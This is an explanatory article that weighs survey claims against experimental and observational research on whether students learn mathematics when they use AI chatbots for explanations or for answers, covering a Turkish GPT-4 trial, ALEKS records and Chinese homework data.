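# AI help with school mathematics: learning concepts versus getting quick answers

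## What the August 2026 report said and what its survey measured

In surveys by RAND, a US research organisation, the share of high school students who reported using AI for homework rose from 49% in May 2025 to 60% that December, according to Education Week (2026). A common view is that whether students learn more or less mathematics this way depends on what they ask for. Wendy Orlando took this view in *AI can be a helpful math tutor if used right*, published on 19 August 2026 in Science News Explores, a magazine for young readers. She ended by advising readers to use AI "to learn concepts, not get answers", and based this advice on a poll of 1,300 students.

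The advice combines two claims. The first is that concept-seeking use, which means asking AI for an explanation, a hint or a check in order to solve problems oneself, improves understanding. The second is that answer-seeking use, which means asking for a solution in order to hand it in or move on, harms learning. Either claim could be true without the other. AI explanations might do very little for students even if copying answers seriously harms their learning, or they might help a great deal even if copying an occasional answer does no harm. Both claims also leave out what the student would have done without AI. A student who asks an AI system to explain factoring might otherwise have asked a teacher, watched a video or given up, and the AI could easily be better than giving up but worse than the teacher.

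"AI" can also mean different things here. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Doubao, answers questions on any subject and was not built for teaching. An AI tutor is built or instructed to teach, usually by giving hints and responding to the student's own work. Orlando used "tutor" for both, though near the end she distinguished multi-use chatbots from mathematics services such as Wolfram|Alpha and from Khanmigo, an education product.

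Researchers have the same trouble with the term. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) described a Stanford research brief that sorts tutoring by how much a human takes part. The categories range from a human tutor doing everything to a student working alone with the AI, as a teenager using ChatGPT at home does. In between, an AI tool assists a human tutor or a human tutor oversees the AI. The evidence for human tutoring is robust, but little research exists on AI alone. In one study, 40 to 47% of students whom researchers left to work independently never used the platform.

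### The survey

The poll came from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM), which runs the MathWorks Math Modeling Challenge, a yearly contest in which small teams of 16- to 18-year-olds from the US, England and Wales spend 14 hours on a real-world problem. More than 3,400 students entered in 2026. SIAM's *Global Survey of Top U.S., U.K Math Students* (2026), a press release of 6 April, gives results from more than 1,300 of them, or roughly four in ten. SIAM says it also polled 250 mathematics teachers, while Orlando gives the number as "more than 200".

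Of the students, 68% used AI for mathematics assignments or exams, most of them only occasionally; 10% used it daily. When asked why, 48% chose understanding concepts without needing a tutor, a third chose checking answers before handing work in, and 24% chose help with assignments and homework. These students seem to lean towards using AI to learn concepts, but the survey's categories are imprecise. "Help with homework" could mean a hint or the whole solution, and a student can check an answer to find and fix a mistake or to copy the right number.

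Science News Explores also reported that 63% of students would always try a problem on their own before going to AI. When students were struggling, their most popular source of help was teachers (58%), followed by classmates (50%), carrying on alone (48%), internet tutorials (46%) and AI (39%). Orlando thought this suggested that students use AI after trying most other sources. The percentages don't support that conclusion. They add up to 241%, so students must have ticked several answers each, and the ranking shows how popular each source was, not the order in which students used them. A student who uses ChatGPT every evening and asks a teacher once a month could have ticked both.

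More than six in ten teachers agreed that an AI tutor could be beneficial. Fifty-five percent said the biggest benefit was that AI can explain step by step how to solve a problem, while almost three in four said their biggest concern was that AI can quickly become a crutch. A complete step-by-step explanation of a homework problem normally ends with the answer, so a student could use the same feature that most of the teachers valued to avoid the work.

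### Where the word "crutch" came from

SIAM itself supplied much of this language, at least in the previous year. SIAM's *M3 Challenge 2025* (2025), the results file of the 2025 student poll, lists the questions and answer options in full. SIAM asked 1,327 students for their best advice on mathematics and AI, and let them tick up to two of six ready-made sentences. The most popular, with 68%, was to treat AI as "a mentor or study partner rather than a crutch". Next, with 49%, was to use it for the process of learning concepts "rather than to give answers". Students could also advise avoiding AI altogether, and 16% did, but no option presented AI as a fast way through homework. SIAM reports that teachers answered similarly, with 61% picking the crutch sentence and 49% the one about process. These figures show how many people agree with sensible advice when they are shown it, not how many would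 have thought of it themselves.

The 2026 teachers probably also picked "crutch" from a list, since several of the student answers in the 2026 release repeat the 2025 options almost word for word. The release gives percentages but doesn't include the questionnaire. It also omits the 63%, the 55% and the crutch figure, which appear only in the magazine.

| Answer students chose | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
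| AI helps me understand concepts without having to get a tutor | 47% | 48% |
| I quickly check answers before handing work in | 29% | a third |
| I use it for help with assignments and homework | 20% | 24% |
| AI has a place, best in coordination with teachers | 43% | 49% |

Orlando's closing quotation from the teacher poll, about students arriving at correct answers themselves, also closely matches the end of the 2025 option on process. The crutch item must have changed somewhat, since it was advice in 2025 and a worry in 2026. Still, teachers most likely chose from a list of worries that included "crutch", because nearly three in four would hardly have come up with the same metaphor in an open-ended answer.

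### What a poll of contest entrants can show

Neither year's poll tested students' mathematics. The closest measure was a 2025 question about whether using AI had changed their scores. Of the students asked, 21% said their scores had improved, 2% said they had worsened, 54% saw no change and 24% were unsure. To answer accurately, students would have to know what their scores would have been without AI, which no student can know. The scores might also include marks for homework that the AI helped with. The percentages include the answers of 378 students who had said they didn't use AI for mathematics. Even if every student who reported an improvement was a user, they would make up 29% of users.

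Students' opinions about what AI can do can differ from their own experience. In the 2025 survey, 56% of students thought AI could reduce mathematics anxiety among students, but only 15% said their own had gone down, and 64% had noticed no change. The follow-up question began "If yes, how so?", but all 1,327 students answered it, although only 749 had said yes. Only 19% of teachers expected AI to reduce anxiety. Orlando was passing on a belief of this kind when she reported that "some students said" AI tutoring could reduce anxiety.

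The survey's respondents had chosen to enter a 14-hour modelling contest. When Loewus (2017), in *Survey*, covered an earlier SIAM poll of entrants, the sponsoring company's chief economist described them as talented, motivated, and generally self-selected or encouraged by teachers. Nearly two-thirds of the students in that poll, taken years before ChatGPT existed, said that understanding the concepts behind formulas worked best for them. So if about half of the 2026 entrants say they use AI to understand concepts, the most likely explanation is that students who already cared about concepts now ask AI about them too. This is weak evidence that AI steers anyone towards concepts, and even weaker evidence about its effect on students who dislike mathematics and need to finish an assignment quickly.

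The teachers are an unusual group as well. Those in SIAM's *Lack of Confidence Biggest Stumbling Block to Performing Well in Math* (2018) coached contest teams, and in 2025 SIAM polled the entrants' own teachers. For 2026 it described them only as US and UK mathematics teachers. Texas Public Radio's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) covers a nationally representative poll of 545 US teachers, 54% of whom said that AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking. The questions differ too much from SIAM's for a direct comparison. One teacher in that story, Christa Corricelli, who works in special education near Boston, expects critical thinking to atrophy in students who lack the self-motivation of the "top 1% of the class". If she is right, SIAM surveyed the students least at risk.

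SIAM's survey gives a fair picture of how students who are keen on mathematics say they use AI, and of what their teachers hope and fear about it. It did not measure how either kind of use affects learning.

### What the people interviewed added

Orlando also spoke to four people who had not taken part in the survey, and they make the stronger arguments in her article. One is Robbie Torney, who leads work on AI and digital assessments at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. He argues that developers design AI to remove friction so that tasks go quickly and smoothly, but that learning "requires friction", meaning that students have to grapple with things that feel hard and come up with their own answers. He suggests that students ask themselves who is doing most of the work, and treat it as a likely sign of trouble if it is the AI.

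This is a proposed mechanism, which the survey does not provide. It would explain why the same chatbot could help one student and harm another, depending on how much effort it leaves to each. It also casts doubt on the first half of the claim, because a very clear explanation removes friction too, and even a well-meaning student who asks for one can end up letting the AI do the thinking. Friction must also stop helping at some point, since otherwise the most confusing textbook would be the best one.

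Amanda Brown, who teaches mathematics at Broomfield High School in Colorado, sees students with perfect homework scores who then "don't pass their test". Her observation is relevant to answer-seeking because it compares work students did with help available to work they did without it. The pattern is consistent with homework outsourcing, which means having AI do most or all of an assignment, but Orlando wrote only that AI "might have" helped with the homework. Other explanations are possible, since students could copy from friends even before chatbots, and some freeze in tests. More important, students who are already lost have the most reason to hand their homework to an AI, and they might have failed the test anyway.

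The two others were Colorado high school seniors. Tiago C.P. won't use AI until he has fully attempted a problem, and Amelie M. suggests adding "Don't give me the answer" to the request. Tiago also estimates that he can catch an AI mistake at least a quarter of the time. This is one student's impression, not a measure of chatbot accuracy, but it suggests that he knows enough mathematics to spot errors, which a student who can't yet do the mathematics would struggle to do.

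### What it would take to test the claim

The trouble with Brown's observation also affects any study that simply compares students who ask AI for explanations with students who ask for answers. Those who ask for explanations are probably keener to begin with, and would score higher even if the AI had no effect. Researchers avoid this problem with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. The students who go without it form the control group. Chance tends to even out the two groups in ability, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured, so if one group later does clearly better, the AI is the likely reason. What that result means depends on whether the control group had, for example, a textbook, a teacher's help or nothing instead. If the question is about learning, both groups have to take an unaided test, with no AI or other outside help. Barshay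 (2026) reported in *Same researcher, opposite results* that studies testing AI tutors have had conflicting results.

Researchers can randomly assign who gets a chatbot, or whether the chatbot gives hints or full solutions, but they can't randomly assign what a student wants from it. A student with a hint-giving tutor may still just want the answer. A trial can therefore test a tool, or an instruction to use it in a certain way, more cleanly than it can test "using AI to learn concepts".

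Trials usually report the gap between groups in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores on a test are; roughly, it is the typical distance between a student's score and the average. The size of an effect is then

effect = (average score with AI − average score of the control group) ÷ SD

Suppose the control group averages 70 points, the AI group averages 72, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect is then 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare a 20-point quiz with a 100-point exam, but it can also make the same gain look larger when scores vary less. Scores would probably vary less among students as alike as SIAM's contest entrants, and with a standard deviation of 5, the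 same two-point gain would be 0.4 SD.

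## Practice performance and learning

Amanda Brown's students had perfect homework but failed their tests. Homework scores measure practice performance, meaning how well a student does on exercises while help is available. Unaided tests come closer to measuring learning, a lasting change in what a student can do without help. Before chatbots, correct homework was at least a rough sign of learning, because most students had to do some of the mathematics to produce it.

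Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, take the distinction between performance and learning from a 2015 review by the psychologists Soderstrom and Bjork. Performance is what an observer sees someone do during a task, and outside support can raise it. To count as learning, a skill must last, and the learner must be able to use it alone and apply it to new problems. Yan and colleagues give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, who may do well on it but remember little later. So even an unaided test can overstate learning if it comes straight after practice.

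Practice performance and learning can move in opposite directions. A practice score counts correct answers, wherever they came from, while learning depends on what the student does along the way, such as recalling a rule, choosing a method or noticing that a result can't be right. Suppose a student works through ten factoring problems alone and gets four right. If she instead copies eight answers from a chatbot and tries only two problems herself, she might hand in nine correct answers after doing a fifth of the practice.

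AI help can also raise both practice performance and learning. If a student would have got stuck on the first of ten problems and given up, a hint that helped her finish all ten would improve her homework and give her more practice. Her homework score would look the same if the AI had just given her the answers, so a teacher would need a test without the AI to tell whether she had learned.

### An experiment in a Turkish high school

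*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of students' practice with AI and their results without it. It reports a randomised trial run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the mathematics problems and examples of the instructions given to the AI.

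About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked on practice problems, the only part that differed between the groups. Finally, everyone took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to take the exam seriously, but also to get the practice answers from any source they could.

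The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. They left honours classes out of the main analysis because the school doesn't fill those at random. The control group practised with the textbook and their notes. The other two groups also got laptops that could open only a chat window running GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

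One of these groups used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The other group used GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had much longer instructions. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask students for their own work first, then start with as little help as possible, and never give the full solution. If a student produced the right answer unprompted, GPT-4 was supposed to confirm it and ask for an explanation. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to every problem, with a list of common mistakes and how to respond to them. Students did not see any of these instructions.

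One 11th-grade practice problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. To solve it, a student has to find the given line's slope (2/3), remember that parallel lines have the same slope, and use the point to get 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The exam asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4, which is y = −2x. A student who had worked through the practice set, which also included a perpendicular line, would know to start with the slope, but copying "2x − 3y + 13 = 0" would not have helped on the exam.

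Graders who did not teach the students marked both parts. The table gives the results out of 100. The changes are the researchers' estimates, adjusted for students' previous grades and for differences between teachers, graders, grade levels and sessions. Each AI group's score is the control average plus that group's change.

| Group | Practice score | Change from control (standard error) | Exam score | Change from control (standard error) |
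|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | | 32.1 | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +13.7 (3.1) | 26.7 | −5.4 (2.2) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +36.1 (3.2) | 31.7 | −0.4 (1.3) |

The study's best-known figures are percentage differences from the control group's averages. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, while exam scores were 17% lower with GPT Base and barely different with GPT Tutor. The percentages sound large partly because the scores were low. The control group averaged 32 points on the exam, so a 17% drop is about five and a half points, or roughly 0.19 SD.

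The standard error shows how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the exam loss with GPT Base could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The comparison the researchers had planned in advance, between the groups' plain averages, gives a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or 11%. Other versions of their analysis give losses between 4.1 and 6.9 points. The 17% figure is one of several estimates, all of which show harm.

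Laptops alone can't explain the loss, since the GPT Tutor group had them too. It is less clear what protected that group, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: it didn't give the answer, and it had the correct solution to work from. GPT Tutor hugely improved practice scores but produced no measurable gain on the exam compared with practising from a textbook. The true effect on exam scores could be anywhere from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that using AI to get answers harms learning than that AI explanations and hints improve it.

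Both AI tools narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap was back to normal in the exam. Weaker students gained the most from GPT Base while they had it, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the AI was helping them catch up. Good grades didn't appear to protect students from this kind of harm. Students with above-average previous grades lost at least as much on the exam as the rest, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Christa Corricelli, the special education teacher near Boston, expected students at the top of the class to be safest. However, good grades aren't the same as self-motivation, which the trial didn't test directly.

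The exam also came minutes after the practice, so it measured what students could do alone at the end of a lesson. That ability is necessary for learning, but the exam didn't test whether students retained it. The GPT Base students might have caught up when they revised for a later test, or fallen further behind as the next topic built on this one.

### Wrong answers or copied answers

GPT-4 often gave these students incorrect solutions. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases, and in 8% it used a sound method but made an arithmetic error. The exam loss could therefore have come from students learning wrong methods. If so, a more accurate chatbot would prevent it.

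Because the exam problems matched the practice problems, the researchers could check whether GPT-4's wrong methods had misled students. If they had, the GPT Base group should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 usually got wrong. The group did score much lower on those practice versions, but the researchers found no clear sign of a similar drop on the exam. GPT-4's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although students who were following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Bastani and colleagues conclude that many students were simply copying GPT-4's answers. However, exam scores were slightly lower where GPT-4 had tended to make arithmetic errors, a borderline result that copying doesn't obviously explain.

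The chat logs support the copying explanation. In the first session, 38% of GPT Base students' first messages about a problem repeated the question, and 29% asked outright for the answer. By the fourth session, these shares were 26% and 36%. Bastani and colleagues count both kinds of message as superficial. That is fair for requests for the answer, but a student who pastes in a question might be hoping for an explanation. GPT Base typically replied with the solution either way.

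Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages than the GPT Base group and spent about two minutes (13%) longer per session in the chat. By the fourth session, they most often opened with an answer of their own (24%) or a request for help (22%). The help requests used a stock sentence, so they aren't strong evidence of hard thinking. Still, classes were randomly assigned to the tools, so the tool itself probably caused much of the difference in what students asked for. Many students evidently try something other than asking for answers when a chatbot won't give them.

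### Whether the result holds up

The chatbots that students use now are several generations newer than GPT-4 and seldom get school problems like these wrong. The error analysis gives a rough idea of how a more accurate model would have changed the results. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated practice gain with GPT Base is about 36 points, as large as with GPT Tutor. The estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so anything from a loss of nine points to a gain of two is plausible, and the harm may or may not remain. A more accurate chatbot would almost certainly make homework look better, but the estimates give little reason to expect much better exam scores than with a textbook.

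Alp Sungu, one of the lead authors, gave Dolan (2026) other reasons for caution in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions, and he said long-term learning needs much more research. The trial also took place in a single school when chatbots were still a novelty. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a formal reply, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in adults working on fractions.

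A trial in university mathematics found that early access to AI tools raised homework scores but did not significantly raise or lower exam scores. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 students on a course about mathematical proof to get a chatbot and a homework-feedback tool either earlier or later in the course. While only the early group had access, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher. According to *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), which appears to describe the same course, this advantage disappeared once the other students got access. If the early group had become better at writing proofs, some of their lead should have remained.

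Later in the course, students who sent more messages to the chatbot did worse on the next exam, by about three points for every 100 messages. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly chosen groups, because students with less confidence in their ability used the chatbot more and might well have scored lower anyway.

Other students have learned more with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They randomly assigned who could use AI, and about 70% of those allowed to use it did. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still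 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead. Its members also wrote better essays without AI that day.

This is a better test of lasting knowledge than the Turkish exam, and it shows that students don't always learn less when they have ChatGPT. But the tests asked about facts and ideas, which a chatbot can explain directly, whereas the Turkish exam asked students to carry out a method. A student can read a good explanation of gene editing and then answer a question about it. Reading a solution to a problem about perpendicular lines is less likely to be enough, because the student has to solve the next problem. The two groups also spent the same amount of time learning on average, so students with AI didn't generally cut their studying short, as they might at home with an assignment to finish.

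### Ten years of ALEKS records

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of that in ordinary student work. They used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that adapts to each student and serves more than four million students a year. Their main data cover 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025, from Grade 5 to college algebra. ALEKS added no AI tutoring or AI-written hints to its lessons or placement tests after ChatGPT came out, so any AI help had to come from outside the platform.

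The records don't show who used a chatbot, so Rismanchian and colleagues compared the time students spent on two kinds of problem in ALEKS. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students in general had become faster or lazier, times should have fallen for both kinds. If they were using chatbots, times for word problems should have fallen relative to times for graph problems, and only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

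Over the next eleven quarters, the time that college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. This pattern makes sense if older students do more of their work alone and have easier access to chatbots. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the fall did not continue an earlier trend.

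Spending less time on word problems could mean that students had used AI explanations to get better at them. Rismanchian and colleagues checked this with 12.2 million answer times from a version of ALEKS that more than 400 US colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take this test at home and others under supervision. In unsupervised tests, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, but under supervision it didn't change. If students had become better at word problems, they would have been faster under supervision too.

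To see what students had retained, the researchers looked at placement tests that students retake after practising on the platform. ALEKS adapts most questions to the student's performance, which would distort a comparison over time, so they used only the one question in thirty that it doesn't adapt. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones.

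Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

A student who gets 80% of word problems right has odds of 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, or four right answers for each wrong one. In a test centre, a 25% fall in the odds would take them from 4 to 3, or 75% correct. That is an apparent loss of five percentage points, whereas 25% fewer correct answers would mean a fall from 80% to 60%. At home without supervision, an 85% rise in the odds would take them from 4 to 7.4, or 88% correct, an apparent gain of eight points.

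Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can account for this reversal. The unsupervised rise is hard to explain in any other way, since students who know less under supervision are unlikely to know more at home. But the rise shows that students used AI during the test, and the fall under supervision could have a separate cause. If students' reading had got worse over these years, for example, they would have struggled more with word problems than with graphs, whether or not they had practised with a chatbot. The fall in study time makes AI a more likely cause of the fall in scores, but the study-time records come from students in ALEKS courses and the retention results from students taking placement tests. The researchers couldn't track whether the students who copied homework were the ones who later got answers wrong.

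The supervised result is also based on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions. Chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.037), and the plausible range runs from a 2% cut in the odds to a 44% cut. For the student who started at 80%, the new score could be anywhere from 69% to just under 80%. The researchers also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random 1,000 times, and 5.6% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one. When they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7%. The first figure is above the usual 5% cut-off and the second is below it. The evidence that students spend less time on word problems is much stronger than the evidence that they retain less.

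Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. It's unclear which result the company would have preferred. As a publisher of learning software, it might welcome evidence against chatbots, but the same evidence suggests that ALEKS gives students credit for skills they don't have.

Sina Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that he worries the same thing is happening in writing and science. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports a similar split across nine subjects in Chinese schools. After students took up AI, homework scores rose by 18% and monthly exam scores fell by 20%.

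### Why reviews of the research look more positive

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, give a much more positive picture and mostly report that generative AI improves learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier meta-analyses whose average effects on achievement or overall learning range from 0.39 to 0.86. These figures are in Hedges' g, which is the effect in standard deviations with a small correction for studies with few participants. The paper's own average, from 36 university studies with 7,229 participants, is 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would lift a student from the middle of the control group to about its 69th percentile.

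In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a prominent meta-analysis of 51 studies that reported "large positive" effects of ChatGPT on student performance, as quoted in Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The journal, *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, so it no longer counts as evidence. According to Government Technology, the retraction notice mentioned "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without saying what they were. 404 Media's headline, *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, is misleading because the two journals only share a publisher.

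The remaining meta-analyses may have a different problem. Yan and colleagues criticise one by Deng and colleagues, which covered 69 studies and found an average effect of about 0.7. Deng and colleagues set out to study learning but reported an effect on academic performance, which Yan and colleagues think probably reflects how well students did on the task at hand. Yan and colleagues didn't recalculate the average without the results measured while students had AI help, so this was a suspicion, though a reasonable one.

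The effect that a meta-analysis recorded for the Turkish trial would depend heavily on whether it used practice or exam scores. For GPT Tutor, the practice scores would give an effect of +1.26 SD, larger than any of the averages above, while the exam scores from the same students would give −0.01 SD. For GPT Base, the effect would be +0.48 SD with practice scores and −0.19 SD with exam scores.

Fan and colleagues' rules for choosing studies don't prevent this. Each study needed a group with AI, a group without it and enough data to calculate an effect, but the outcome didn't have to be an unaided test. Fan and colleagues also counted motivation and attitudes as learning outcomes, and accepted students' ratings of themselves. They found no significant difference between results from self-ratings, expert ratings and standardised tests, so self-ratings alone probably don't explain the positive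 average. But they didn't compare studies that allowed AI in the test with studies that banned it.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, did make that comparison, for students learning to program. They found ten studies with 1,069 participants, and in three of these the AI group could still use AI in the exam. Access to AI in the exam made a significant difference to the results (p = 0.007), more than any other factor they examined. This supports Yan and colleagues' suspicion that a meta-analysis has to separate tests taken with AI from tests taken without it. The average effect across all ten studies was 0.14, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.47, so it could easily be zero.

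Ten studies is a small sample, and results from programming may not apply to school mathematics. The criticism also doesn't explain every positive result, since Contractor and Reyes found gains on tests without AI. Some of the variation must come from the tools and from what researchers compare them with. Contractor and Reyes point out that many experiments use specially adapted AI systems instead of the chatbots students normally use, and some compare AI with another form of active teaching instead of ordinary study. A student therefore can't learn from an average across all of these whether asking ChatGPT for help will leave her better prepared for a test.

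## Asking for the answer and asking for an explanation

Whether ChatGPT helps a student prepare for a test could depend on what she asks it. But using it to get answers differs from using it to learn concepts both in what she asks for and in why she asks, and the request doesn't always match the reason.

### Five requests about one equation

Take the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. A student can solve it in three steps:

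1. Multiply out the bracket: 3x − 12 = 2x + 5.
2. Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 12 = 5.
3. Add 12 to both sides: x = 17.

With x = 17, both sides of the original equation equal 39, so the answer is right. Suppose she asks a chatbot for help in one of five ways.

| Request | A typical reply | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Give me the answer | x = 17 | Nothing |
| Check my answer, x = 9 | That's wrong: you multiplied x by 3 but not the 4 | Correct the mistake and solve the equation again |
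| What is the first step? | Multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 | Two more steps |
| Why may I subtract 2x from both sides? | Both sides are the same number, so they stay equal if you take the same amount from each | Solve the equation |
| Show me a full solution, then set me a similar problem | The three steps above, then 4(x − 3) = 3x + 2 | Solve the new equation (x = 14) |

The student's wording may not show whether she is seeking an answer or a concept. When she asks only for the answer, she might want the number 17 to check her own result, as she would with the answers at the back of a textbook. Her question about subtracting 2x seems to seek a concept, but she might understand exactly why she can subtract 2x and still get the bracket wrong.

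Asking for the first step is harder to classify. If she asks only once, she gets a hint. If she keeps asking for the next step, she has the whole solution after three questions and has done no algebra. Asking the chatbot to check her work can also give her the answer, if it replies "No, it's 17". Even a check that doesn't reveal the answer does some of the mathematics for her, because she could have put 9 into the equation herself and seen that one side comes to 15 and the other to 23.

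The distinction between asking for the answer and asking for an explanation works worst when a student asks for a full solution followed by a similar problem. A teacher reading the chat might count this as answer-seeking because the student is given the answer. If the student skips the new problem, she has only copied, but if she solves it without looking back, she will have done more algebra than a student who only asked why she could subtract 2x.

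The wording of a request is only a clue. It would be more useful to know what the student did next, and whether she could then solve 4(x − 3) = 3x + 2 alone. Researchers rarely know both, so they have used substitutes, such as what students say they want, how long they take or what they type.

Asking students directly has the advantage of measuring their purpose. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), 112 ninth-graders at three German academic secondary schools picked their goals before chatting with an AI. They could choose to understand concepts, learn procedures, solve specific problems or finish as soon as possible. Solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 mostly calls for learning a procedure, which doesn't fit neatly under either "concepts" or "answers". The students were preparing for a test and had no set problems to hand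 in, so they had little to gain from copying, unlike students with homework due the next day.

### What happened when Chinese students took up AI

Strömberg and colleagues studied the ordinary homework of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China, using 30 months of records up to June 2025. That month, the local education bureau asked the students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80% used it, most often for mathematics. They chose their own tools, mainly general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The bureau also supplied scores from monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, and records of when students opened and submitted each assignment.

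Because nobody assigned these students to use AI, Strömberg and colleagues compared how each group's scores changed. They took the students who started using AI in a particular month and measured how far their average score moved between the month before and some later month. They then measured the change over the same period for students who never took up AI, and subtracted it:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (never-adopters after − never-adopters before)

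The researchers set the average score of students not using AI at 100. Exam scores fell from about 100 to about 80 among students who adopted AI and stayed at about 100 among those who never did, so the effect is (80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20. The researchers repeated this calculation for every starting month and averaged the results.

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as an unusually hard exam, and any fixed difference between them, such as one group always being a little weaker. It can't remove the effect of something else that changed for adopters just as they took up AI. The method therefore assumes that without AI, the two groups' scores would have kept moving in parallel. The scores had moved in parallel before adoption, when the groups' averages differed by only about 0.2%.

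The 18% rise in homework scores and the 20% fall in monthly exam scores are averages for six to ten months after students started using AI. By then, the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. In mathematics the exam loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 20th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The loss was small in the first month and grew for about half a year. It was similar (23%) on county-wide exams, so it can't have come from teachers changing their own exams.

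Scores on the high-stakes entrance exams fell more slowly, probably because these exams cover several years of material, some of it learned before students had AI. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college one. Across all adopters, many of them recent, scores were about 7% lower. These estimates are less reliable than those for monthly exams because students sit an entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use earlier scores from other exams as the baseline.

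### Fast and slow homework

Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes. They got high homework scores, about what chatbots achieve on similar problems, but did very badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues call this homework outsourcing. They call it "full" outsourcing when a student finishes an assignment in under 45 minutes, as half of those who had used AI for more than five months did.

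Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, describes that half as having "essentially stopped doing their homework independently". This is the most likely explanation for such fast, accurate work, but the records contain only times and scores, not chats. Half of established AI users is also well under half of all students.

The other established users took 50 to 65 minutes, as long as many non-users, and scored about the same on exams as non-users who took equally long. (The paper's abstract says they had "small learning losses".) They scored higher on homework than non-users, so they were probably using AI for homework as well. Their earlier exam scores were close to the average, so they hadn't been unusually good students before.

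Time spent on an assignment doesn't show that these slower students used AI to learn concepts while the faster ones used it to get answers. A student who spends 55 minutes might ask for explanations throughout, or copy the three hardest answers and work through the rest. And if the slower students did use AI mainly for explanations, they still did no better on the exam than everyone else did after ordinary homework. The study is consistent with careful use being harmless, but it gives no sign that it helps.

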